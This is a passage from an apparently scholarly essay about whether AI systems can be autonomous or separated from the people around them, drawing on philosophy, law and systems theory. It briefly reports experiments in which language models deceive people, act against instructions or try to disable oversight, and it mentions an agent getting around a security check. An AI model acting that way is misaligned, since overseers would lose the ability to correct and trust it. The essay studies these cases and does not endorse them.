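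Glen Weyl argues that when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful, because they are not part of how people produce things. When he repeated the talk at Columbia University on 1 December, he told the audience that "we are the superintelligence", according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It’s Social*.

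Weyl's warning makes sense only if engineers can separate digital systems from people. His argument is therefore about how to build AI, and it doesn't support the claim that separation is impossible. His examples are also evidence against that claim. A corporation can outlive all its original employees because it replaces them one at a time. It clearly needs some people today, but the example doesn't show how many of its jobs software could fill.

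### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists go further and deny that agency belongs to any individual, human or artificial. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status that people give one another in social life. They disagree with Alan Chan and colleagues, who treat the agency of AI systems as real and a matter of degree. Timaite and Castelle argue that it makes no sense to say a model's agency is increasing, and that researchers should instead study when people start treating a model as an agent. In one experiment they cite, some participants found a chatbot agent-like after talking to it and others did not.

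Timaite and Castelle borrowed a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers other people's praise or blame, the right to act in a certain way and the duty to do so. Timaite and Castelle then compared six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997. All six included control and design. Only the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many agents, also included anticipation and duty, and none mentioned praise, blame or rights.

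Timaite and Castelle apply the same analysis to experiments on deception by language models. In some of these, researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve some goal and then observe whether it deceives anyone to achieve it. Timaite and Castelle argue that these researchers have already given the model a duty to follow instructions and credited it with anticipating other people's behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the researchers find an agent. They conclude that the models really are agents, but only for these researchers.

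This is a fair complaint about experiments that write the motive into the prompt, but the general theory has a problem. A system's ability to control its behaviour or anticipate a reaction seems to depend on the system, whatever anyone thinks of it. An agent that gets around a security check has done so even if everyone regards it as a mere tool. Accountability does depend on other people, because it means answering to someone. A machine might therefore be highly flexible while nobody holds it to account, and this combination is what many people who worry about autonomous AI have in mind.

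Timaite and Castelle argue more convincingly about motives. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by presenting its product as an agent that acted on its own. They would rather have regulators license systems to act within set limits. California has done this with self-driving cars and has sometimes withdrawn permission. They also suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a present and expect one in return. If users find these questions absurd, they do not yet treat the machine as an agent.

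### The responsibility gap

The rule that people answer for their machines is harder to apply when the machines learn. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in the manual how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

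Matthias then describes an office lift system that learns from traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. The wait was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, and its designers must allow them. In another of his cases, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

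Like a fire alarm or an airbag, a lift has a maker and an owner, but nobody directs it from one floor to the next. Putting a supervisor in charge of a machine would not always help, because people cannot effectively supervise one that has better information than they do or that handles too many variables too quickly. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If every copy came with a pathologist to check it, nobody would need the program. He thinks society will not give up such machines, and so will face more and more cases in which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

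Johnson and Verdicchio answer that people set things up this way. They say the designers who gave the robot dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. Releasing a robot that can hurt people is also a human act, and those who release it are responsible for the consequences.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reviews several other replies. One group of philosophers rejects the principle that responsibility requires control. Strict liability is a precedent, because it makes a company pay even for harm that it could not prevent. Another group holds that engineers take on responsibility for risky products when they enter the profession. Johnson argues that people who fear a responsibility gap misunderstand how technologies develop and what responsibility is. They seem to think that the nature of a technology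 determines who can be responsible for it. But if people decide who will answer for a machine, as lawmakers did with strict liability, then a gap exists only where they have not made anyone responsible.

The reply about the robot dog is convincing because the missing instruction is obvious. The lift is a harder case because no extra instruction would have ruled out the long wait, short of stopping the system from learning. Johnson could still point to whoever chose to sell or install a lift that learns, and Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", and he is right. Both sides can therefore be correct, since someone is answerable for the decision that made such waits possible even if nobody may deserve blame for this particular one.

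A legal remedy may also close only part of the responsibility gap. The overview article *Responsibility Gaps* defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. Strict liability would compensate the injured child's family, but a company can owe money without deserving blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm. For instance, a hospital's insurer might pay a patient for a program's false diagnosis even though no doctor could explain to her why the program had made it.

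Naming too many people can also obscure who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that when people and machines share tasks in a complex system, it becomes harder to say who was responsible for a failure. Johnson and Verdicchio's list runs from those who fund research to those who monitor the machine, and each of them can blame someone else on it. The list is useful only if it comes with an account of what each person should have done and didn't.

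### Operators by legal role

The European Union's AI Act handles this by assigning duties to roles. Assuming the software company bought the overnight agent from an AI developer, the definitions in Article 3, summarized here, apply as follows.

| Term | Definition in outline | In the overnight case |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions | The agent |
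| Provider | A person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The AI developer |
| Deployer | A person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity | The software company |
| Operator | A provider, deployer, product manufacturer, authorised representative, importer or distributor | Both companies |

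The agent has two legal operators even at three in the morning, when nobody at either company is steering it. The deployer is normally the engineer's employer, because she works under its authority. If she ran the same agent at home on her household accounts, she would not be a deployer, even while she was watching it and could stop it.

Legislators also left people out of the definition of an AI system. They defined the system as machine-based and gave duties to the people and organisations around it according to their roles. This keeps attention on the people and organisations responsible, which is much of what Johnson and Verdicchio want, but it does not make them parts of the system.

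### A discovery or a decision about words

Johnson and Verdicchio present their definition as a proposal meant to give people a clearer language for talking about AI. An investigator can discover who labelled the data, who approved the launch, and whether anyone was monitoring the machine, but whether to call the machine and all these people together "the AI system" is a decision about words. Dignum comes close to saying so when she writes that the technology cannot be separated from its social surroundings "when considering effects and the governance thereof". Someone examining a fault in the code may have good reason to separate the technology from those surroundings.

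The decision to include people in the definition of an AI system matters when the definition is used as a prediction. It makes an AI system without people a contradiction in terms, but one can still ask whether the computers and robots could keep running without anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio treat that question as more or less settled in *AI Anxiety*. They criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that escapes human control, for supposing that future AI will function without people to maintain its physical and social infrastructure. They compare this to a stock exchange where trading programs carry on after the investors and the companies have gone.

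An exchange like that would indeed be pointless, because shares mean nothing without people. A power station is different, since it could go on supplying a data centre whether or not anyone cared about the result, if something kept it in repair. Whether machines could do the repairs is an engineering question. Johnson and Verdicchio add that people would have to make many decisions before such machines could exist. That is true, but those decisions could lead to machines that work without further human decisions.

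## The view that a machine can be autonomous while depending on people

The first argument for the compatibility view is that if depending on others ruled out autonomy, as the inseparability claim implies, no human being would be autonomous. People eat what farmers grow, learn to speak from the adults who raise them, and rely on gut bacteria to digest part of their food. Yet a free person has autonomy that a prisoner lacks, even if both depend on others equally. A prisoner in solitary confinement may deal with fewer people in a week than a shopkeeper does in an hour, but he lacks autonomy because guards decide where he goes and what he does there.

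The Defense Science Board wrote, in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval, that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". Bradshaw and colleagues add that no person can perform competently in every task and situation. Both statements are true, but they put machines and people in the same position. An officer can accept both and still distinguish a recruit who needs an order for every step from a scout who can choose his own route for a week. If a machine could be like the scout, it would matter little that it was not "fully" autonomous in the Board's sense.

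A defender of the inseparability claim could reply that farmers don't direct the people they feed, whereas a machine depends on the very people who give it orders. But a soldier also depends on an army that gives him orders and can recall him, and some soldiers still have much more freedom than others. The comparison with people shows that dependence alone doesn't exclude autonomy, but it doesn't show what makes a machine autonomous. A toaster also depends on people, and nobody thinks it is autonomous, so the difference between the scout and the toaster must be something other than independence.

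### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers have developed accounts on which a person can depend heavily on others and still govern herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to assume an ideal of the self-sufficient "self-made man". Later writers kept the concept without that assumption, taking autonomy to mean acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. They call it "relational" because other people and social conditions help to form these. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited a collection of essays on the subject in 2000, classified both the criticisms of the older ideal and the theories that replaced it.

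According to causal theories, relationships help a person become autonomous or prevent her from doing so. Annette Baier calls people "second persons", the heirs of those who formed and cared for them. Jennifer Nedelsky argues that people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends, not through isolation. By analogy, training on text that people wrote could help make an AI agent autonomous rather than count against its autonomy.

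In constitutive theories, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person has actual power over the choices that shape her life, so a slave cannot be autonomous, whatever he thinks or wants. A slave owner may depend on slaves for every meal and still be free, so dependence is not what disqualifies the slave. The agent repairing the billing program overnight would fail Oshana's test, because the company can stop it, retrain it or give it other work. It would have a stronger claim to autonomy under theories that consider only a particular choice. One requires a wide enough range of significant options at the time, and an agent deciding how to repair a program may have many.

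Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is autonomous. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his. Under procedural theories, her autonomy depends on whether she has reflected on her motives or, in Harry Frankfurt's version, wholeheartedly identifies with them, so proceduralists may have to call her autonomous. Under strong substantive theories, a preference for subservience can never be autonomous. Developers often train AI models to put the user's wishes first, and theorists would disagree in the same way about a model that came to endorse this training. It is unclear whether any current model reflects on its motives as procedural theories require.

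Because these theories are about people, they cannot show that any machine is autonomous. They do show that a careful definition of autonomy need not require self-sufficiency. Constitutive theories also give some support to the joint-work view, because they make autonomy depend partly on circumstances. On these theories, the same software might be autonomous in one company but not in another.

### Who selects the action

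A second argument for the compatibility view is that a machine's autonomy depends on who selects its actions, not on who built it or supplies its power. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) accept the complaint about sociotechnical blindness but "reach the opposite conclusion" about whether AI agency is real. They think denying it also does harm, because people who consider AI agency impossible will not recognise when they are giving up their own. They also dispute Johnson and Verdicchio's statement that the designers of computational artefacts control how the artefacts behave.

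Chan and colleagues do not define a threshold for agency. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers have set without their specifying how. The engineer told the overnight agent to repair the billing program, but not which lines to change.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. It is high if the agent's repairs go straight into the program that bills customers, and lower if they wait for the engineer's approval.
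- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective, such as making every test pass.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which a system makes decisions that build on one another to reach a goal, or predicts far ahead. An agent that writes a test to reproduce a fault, changes the code and runs the test again is doing this on a small scale.

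They illustrate the difference with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Its user would not have to decide which papers were relevant, and might not be able to.

Chan and colleagues hold that a machine can run unattended without having agency. They cite a definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, and they accept that many factory robots have it. But they say these robots lack agency because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

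They also distinguish agency from responsibility, borrowing from principal-agent theory in economics. The theory describes how a principal delegates tasks to an agent who has different incentives and information. An employer, for example, can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee chose what to do.

This account contradicts the inseparability claim less than it might seem to. Underspecification presupposes that somebody set the goal, so a highly agentic system may still depend on people. Directness of impact depends on how people have installed the system. The joint-work view gains some support from the fact that the engineer could reduce her agent's agency by requiring approval for every repair, without altering the agent.

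The disagreement is about control. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs, much as Matthias did with his learning lift. They cite research on algorithms that predict what users will like. Depending on how developers train it, such an algorithm may learn to shift users' interests instead of getting better at prediction. Nobody chose this effect, even though the developers chose the training procedure. This is better evidence that designers lack full control than any fact about who built the machine.

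### Where the goals come from

A critic can accept that a machine selects its actions but object that it does so to reach somebody else's goal. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that AI researchers define an agent by how it turns perceptions into actions, with goals that come from outside. Philosophers usually require an agent to have deliberated about goals it set for itself. They also contrast autonomous beings, which prescribe their own rules, with automata, which follow an external program. *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* (2024) makes the stronger objection that supposedly autonomous machines are extensions of human cognition because they run on written code.

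The standard reply is that human goals come from outside too. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, note that genes and environment shape people's goals and actions. Nobody chooses to feel hungry, and few people choose the ambitions they grow up with. If goals that came from outside didn't count as one's own, people would have no goals of their own either.

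The critic may answer that genes have no purposes, whereas designers choose a machine's goals for their own benefit. Holroyd's *The metaphysics of relational autonomy* describes two debates, one about whether causal determinism threatens self-government and the other about whether oppressive social conditions do. The critic's objection draws on both worries. Every goal, human or artificial, has earlier causes, so those causes cannot distinguish machines from people. One party's power over another can distinguish them, but that power concerns who has control now, not where the goals came from. Even if parents raise a daughter to take over the farm for their own benefit, her decision to do so is still her own if she could have refused.

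A machine's goal may also differ from the one its designers had. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes an agent's design objective from the agent's own goal. Designers who want power might build an agent that trades shares very well but has no goal of gaining power and no understanding of how its trading affects society. Training might also give an agent a goal its designers did not want. In either case, an observer could not work out the agent's goal just from knowing what the designers wanted.

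In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe treat an agent as autonomous if it can generate its own goals. Many researchers instead measure autonomy by how little an agent depends on others. Luck and colleagues reject this measure because an agent can generate a goal and then need help to achieve it. Bradshaw and colleagues read them as equating autonomy with self-sufficiency. This seems mistaken, since Luck and colleagues explicitly allow an autonomous agent to depend on others, and their account is closer to self-directedness.

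On their account, goals arise from motivations, the lasting drives and preferences that characterise an agent. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. If every agent adopted its goals from another agent, there would be no first source, so some agents must generate goals from motivations that are part of them. Johnson and Verdicchio would trace the chain further, to whoever gave the machine its motivations. But a person's hunger can also be traced back to evolution, and people still count the decision to cook as the cook's own.

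The drawback is that very simple machines may count as autonomous. Luck and colleagues cite a proposal to give robots "desires" to save energy and keep their batteries charged, which its author likened to laziness and hunger. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has something like the desire to keep its battery charged, but few people would call it autonomous for that reason. Luck and colleagues cannot easily reply that it has only a little autonomy, because they treat autonomy as all or nothing.

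In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) sets a much higher standard for autonomy. He finds engineers' use of "autonomous" "oddly weak" because it assumes that the machine's purpose is fixed. A self-driving car chooses how to reach a destination, but it cannot give up driving to pursue justice. A fully autonomous agent, in his sense, could decide its own final goal.

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, think a rational machine would never change its final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal. Totschnig replies that these writers rely on questionable assumptions about goals and values. An AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might change its final goal as that understanding developed. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone can build such an AI today.

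Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees with Totschnig that an AI might change its final goal, but doubts that it must be able to do so to be fully autonomous. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so it might take an action that unexpectedly changed its goal. Another agent might always pursue the good of humanity while taking up and dropping lesser goals, such as making paper clips. Dennis thinks it unclear whether such an agent would be only weakly autonomous. A doctor who cares only about curing people is not less autonomous for it. Totschnig could answer that the doctor was able to choose another life, and Dennis and Totschnig disagree about whether that unused ability matters.

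Segerdahl (2022), writing about Totschnig's paper, questions the whole comparison. It seems to him that philosophers treat projecting a human self-image onto future AI as a goal, and argue only about which image is right. His worry applies most to Totschnig's standard, which comes from Kant's account of the human will, and less to that of Chan and colleagues, which leaves out consciousness and moral agency.

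Researchers still use goal generation as a test of autonomy. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* measures autonomy partly by whether an agent generates goals and tasks without explicit instruction. It also counts the ability to judge when outside help is necessary, so an agent can score well by recognising that it depends on others. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* claims that agentic AI already generates and modifies its own objectives, but it requires only that a system keep adjusting itself to match expectation and result, which a fairly simple control loop could do. The overnight agent certainly sets itself subgoals, such as finding out why a test fails, but nothing in the example suggests that it chose to work on billing.

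### Two papers against full autonomy

Adewumi and colleagues oppose fully autonomous AI, and so do Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the company Hugging Face, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Contrary to the inseparability claim, both groups treat fully autonomous AI as possible, but they define full autonomy differently.

Adewumi and colleagues use three levels of autonomy from a 1990 model. At the first level, a system achieves objectives someone has set; at the second, it adapts to changes in its environment; and at the third, it develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight.

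Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The model chooses between paths at the second level, selects tools and how to use them at the third, and decides whether to continue and which step to take at the fourth. Developers still determine which functions exist at these four levels. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues separate this level from the others because developers can no longer prevent security breaches by limiting the code available to the agent.

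| | Adewumi and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Develop its own objectives | Write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints |
| Where the task may come from | The system itself | A user's request |
| Effect of human oversight | A system under responsible oversight is not fully autonomous | Oversight is what the system's freedom to write code could override |
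| The overnight agent | Not fully autonomous, because the engineer set its objective | Perhaps fully autonomous, depending on its constraints |

The last row depends on how one reads Mitchell and colleagues' definition of a fully autonomous agent, which is ambiguous. Their table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code, which many coding agents in 2026 do routinely. By that definition, developers have already built what the paper warns against. The paper's text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a test environment, at least while the confinement works. Whether an agent is fully autonomous would then depend on how well someone has restricted it.

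A system could also be fully autonomous by Adewumi and colleagues' definition but not by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. An example would be an unsupervised robot that chooses its own objectives but uses only functions its developers wrote. Schulz, Robinson and Moles, in *Social and Ethical Implications of Fully Autonomous AI*, use the phrase differently, for an AI that acts in the economy as a worker, a capitalist or a consumer.

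The two groups have similar reasons for their positions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they find no clear benefit in giving up all of it. They describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human checks, but those computers were far below the top of the paper's scale of autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues worry more about AI systems with harmful goals, and cite tests in which models acted against instructions or tried to disable oversight.

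Warning against full AI autonomy does not prove that it is possible. Mitchell and colleagues hardly need to prove this, because their example of the top level consists of one command that generates code from a user's request and another that runs it. Adewumi and colleagues have more to prove, because it is harder to establish that a machine has developed an objective of its own. They respond to the view that full autonomy is unattainable, but only to the argument that a rational machine would never change its final goal. They rely on Totschnig's reply and on the same tests of AI models. Neither the argument nor the reply concerns a machine's dependence on power stations, chip factories or maintenance staff.

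Someone who believes that machines will always need people could still accept that the dangers described in both papers are real, because neither definition requires a machine to do without its makers or maintainers. Under Adewumi and colleagues' definition, a company could make a third-level system fully autonomous by removing its human overseers, even if hundreds of technicians kept the data centre running.

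## How to tell where a system ends: strength of coupling and statistical independence

Whether the technicians who keep a data centre running belong to an AI system or to its environment depends on where the system's boundary lies. If all boundaries were equally good, nobody could settle whether a machine is separable from its operators. Some boundaries describe the world better than others, though engineers often treat the boundary as the observer's choice. Researchers have proposed ways to compare possible boundaries. One method measures how strongly the parts interact. Another uses statistics to check whether everything that links the inside to the outside passes through a known set of variables. Biologists look at which parts build and repair one another.

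### How strongly the parts interact

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle at first, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

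Simon concluded from such cases that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that its long-run behaviour depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how temperatures in the building will change next.

Suppose a smaller building has four rooms in two pairs. The rooms within a pair exchange heat at a rate of 1 per minute, so if one is a degree warmer than the other, it is cooling at one degree per minute and the other is warming at the same rate. Each room also exchanges heat with its counterpart in the other pair, but at a rate of only 0.01 per minute. The first pair starts at 26 and 18 degrees, and the second at 18 and 10.

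One room in a pair cools as fast as the other warms, so the difference between them shrinks at twice the exchange rate, or 2 per minute. A quantity that decays at a rate r halves in about 0.693/r, so this difference halves in about 0.35 minutes. By the same reasoning, the difference between the two pairs' average temperatures shrinks at 0.02 per minute and halves in about 35 minutes. After two minutes, the rooms within each pair are 0.15 degrees apart, while the pairs' averages, which began 8 degrees apart, still differ by 7.7 degrees.

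Someone who ignored the second pair would predict that the first pair's average stays at 22 degrees. The last column of the table gives the error in that prediction after two minutes, for different rates of exchange between the pairs.

| Exchange rate between pairs (per minute) | Difference within a pair halves in | Difference between pairs halves in | Error from ignoring the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
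| 0.01 | 0.35 minutes | 35 minutes | 0.2 degrees |
| 0.1 | 0.35 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.3 degrees |
| 0.5 | 0.35 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 3.5 degrees |
| 1 | 0.35 minutes | 0.35 minutes | 3.9 degrees |

At a rate of 0.01, each pair can be treated as a unit over the next few minutes. At 0.5, the difference between the pairs lasts only twice as long as the difference within them, so there is hardly any period over which treating a pair as a unit helps. At 1, there is no more reason to group the rooms this way than to pair each room with its counterpart.

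The walls determine the rates, and the analyst chooses the span of time and how much error to accept. Simon acknowledged that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on how good an approximation we insist on. But the choice often makes little difference. He gives typical energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole for the covalent bonds inside molecules and about 10 for hydrogen bonds. Any cut-off between these figures divides a glass of water into the same molecules. Where there is no such gap, as with the rooms at a rate of 0.5, the boundary is arbitrary.

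Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common because complex things form more easily from parts that hold together on their own. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Simon used the story to explain evolution, but it also bears on separability, because Hora's subassemblies stay intact outside a watch even though they are useful only inside one.

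### An agent and the person it consults

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent and a person. Suppose the agent takes about one step a second, such as reading a file or running a short test. If it consults the person every second and acts on her answers, they change its course as often as its own steps do. Predicting even the next minute of its work would require predicting her answers, so it makes sense to treat the two as one system. If it consults her once a day, it takes tens of thousands of steps between conversations, and for most purposes one can treat it as a separate system over an hour. Over a month she matters again, though mainly through the general direction of her instructions. If it never consults her, one can leave her out over any period, provided that nothing else she does affects it.

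How often the agent and the person talk is only a rough guide to how strongly they are coupled. The rates in the heat example measure how much one room changes another, so the equivalent for the agent is how much its later behaviour would change if the person gave a different answer. A supervisor who approves every step without reading it interacts with the agent constantly but hardly affects it, while one who sends a single message a day may redirect everything it does. Distance is an even poorer guide. Simon observed that telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions between people who are far apart, and proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom instead of who lives near whom. By that standard, a pilot who steers a drone from 7,000 miles away is more closely coupled to it in flight than the mechanic who fuelled it that morning.

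Near-decomposability has a serious limitation in disputes about control because it is based on the influence people actually exert. A technician who could shut the agent down but never does has no measurable effect on it. The method would therefore leave her outside the system, although she may have more power over the agent than anyone who talks to it. Accounting for her requires a definition of the boundary based on control.

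The method also works best when systems nest neatly inside larger ones, and many do not. *Complex systems* (2011), a discussion of Simon's ideas, notes that labour unions and corporate lobbies influence politics without being parts of the state. They also act in other systems, as when a lobby group affects both government policy and a healthcare company's strategy. Simon made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. AI agents have similar overlapping connections. The same model may run in the agents of thousands of companies, all of which draw power from a few grids. Anyone who claims that a machine is inseparable from "the" larger system around it assumes that there is only one such system.

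### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 to simplify reasoning about probabilities. A Markov blanket around some variables is a set of other variables that, once known, makes everything further out irrelevant to estimating them. If i stands for the inner states, w for the world outside and b for the blanket, the definition is:

p(i, w | b) = p(i | b) × p(w | b)

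The vertical bar means "given". Once b is known, the probability of any combination of inner and outer states is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning about w does not change the best estimate of i. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that some authors reserve the name "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, adapt one of Pearl's examples. A burglar, a neighbour's cat or a power surge can set off a motion-detecting burglar alarm. Another neighbour, John, has promised to phone if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket around John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. Someone who knows the state of both learns nothing more about whether he will phone by finding out about the cat.

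The blanket around a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For the movement, these are the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it could also set off the alarm. If the alarm rings without a surge, movement becomes more likely.

A chain of three variables shows how conditional independence could mark the edge of a machine. Suppose the world is in state 0 or state 1, equally often. A sensor copies the world correctly with probability 0.9, and the machine's inner state copies the sensor correctly with probability 0.9. The inner state matches the world if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The inner state therefore depends heavily on the world. But if the sensor reads 1, the inner state is 1 with probability 0.9, whether the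 world is in state 0 or state 1. Once the sensor's reading is known, the state of the world gives no further information about the inner state, so the sensor is a Markov blanket between the world and the inner state.

Now add an operator who can see the world. Half the time, at random, she sets the inner state to match the world, whatever the sensor reads. When the sensor reads 1 and the world is in state 1, the inner state is 1 with probability 0.95. When the sensor reads 1 but the world is in state 0, that probability falls to 0.45. The inner state now depends strongly on the world even when the sensor reading is known, so the sensor alone is no longer a blanket.

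An analyst can restore the blanket in two ways. The analyst can count the operator's interventions as a second input, so that given the sensor reading and what the operator did, if anything, the state of the world again gives no further information about the machine. Or the analyst can count the operator as part of the inside, so that her eyes become a second sensor and the blanket consists of what both sensors register. The probabilities are the same either way, so the analyst cannot use them to decide whether she is part of the system, but can use them to rule out any description of the machine that leaves her out altogether.

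The size of the error depends on how often she intervenes. If she sets the inner state only once in a thousand times, the two probabilities become 0.9001 and 0.8991. Strictly speaking, the sensor still fails as a blanket, but nobody could detect the failure without a huge number of observations. In practice, this method therefore needs a cut-off, as Simon's does.

When the agent repairs a billing program overnight, its inputs are the engineer's instructions, the files it reads and the results of its tests. But training has also left it with information about the world that appears in none of those inputs. Someone who knew only that night's inputs could therefore make a better guess about the agent's inner state by learning more about the world. The inputs form a proper blanket only if they include the training data. The people who wrote that data do influence the agent, but through an interface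 that closed months ago, so they cannot use it to change what the agent does next.

### Whether blankets are real boundaries

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role in *Life as we know it* (2013), which argued that life is an "inevitable and emergent property" of random systems that have a Markov blanket and are ergodic, meaning roughly that their behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern. If the parts of such a system affect each other only at short range, distant parts will be independent given what lies between them, so there will be a Markov blanket. The states inside the blanket will then appear to minimise free energy, a statistical quantity that is high when a model fits its observations badly. They will therefore look as if they were modelling the world and acting on it to preserve themselves.

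Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, extended this to whole organisms. They hold that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that systems with blankets can combine into a larger system with its own blanket, as cells do in a body.

Friston supported his argument with a simulation of a "primordial soup", which Bruineberg and colleagues examine in detail. Particles move through a viscous fluid and affect one another at short range, through both Newtonian and electrochemical forces. One third of them cannot affect the others electrochemically. When the simulation ends, the analyst makes a table of which particles affect which and uses it to pick out the eight most densely connected ones, which count as "internal". The analyst then applies the rule about causes, effects and rival causes to find the blanket around them. In the resulting picture, the blanket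 surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that the analyst makes several choices. The table of connections includes the electrochemical forces but ignores the Newtonian ones, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would produce a very different table. The analyst also has to decide which particles are internal before looking for a blanket. Friston did this by finding the most densely connected group, which is close to Simon's method, so strength of interaction had already largely determined where the boundary would fall. The blanket's ring shape is also unsurprising, since all the forces are short-range.

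Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object to the conclusion that Markov blankets are real boundaries. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They think that some researchers have confused the two, like someone who mistakes the contour lines on a map for features of the mountain, and they call this a "reification fallacy". They quote a paper in which Micah Allen and Friston state that the very existence of a system depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The mathematics does not establish this. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that someone could defend real blankets, but only with extra philosophical premises.

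Defenders of Friston's theory have several replies. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket are one construct in different mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change over time. It adds that one can treat the theory as a useful instrument without claiming that blankets are real. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the instrumental and realist readings. These replies make the theory easier to defend by weakening its claims. If a blanket is only a useful instrument, finding one around a machine does not prove that the machine is a separate thing.

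Others doubt that blankets have much bearing on such questions. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) contends that Friston blankets do not achieve what their proponents expect, even if one accepts the concept. According to *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), an agent that intervenes in the world needs a representation of its own boundary to work out what its actions caused, and this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

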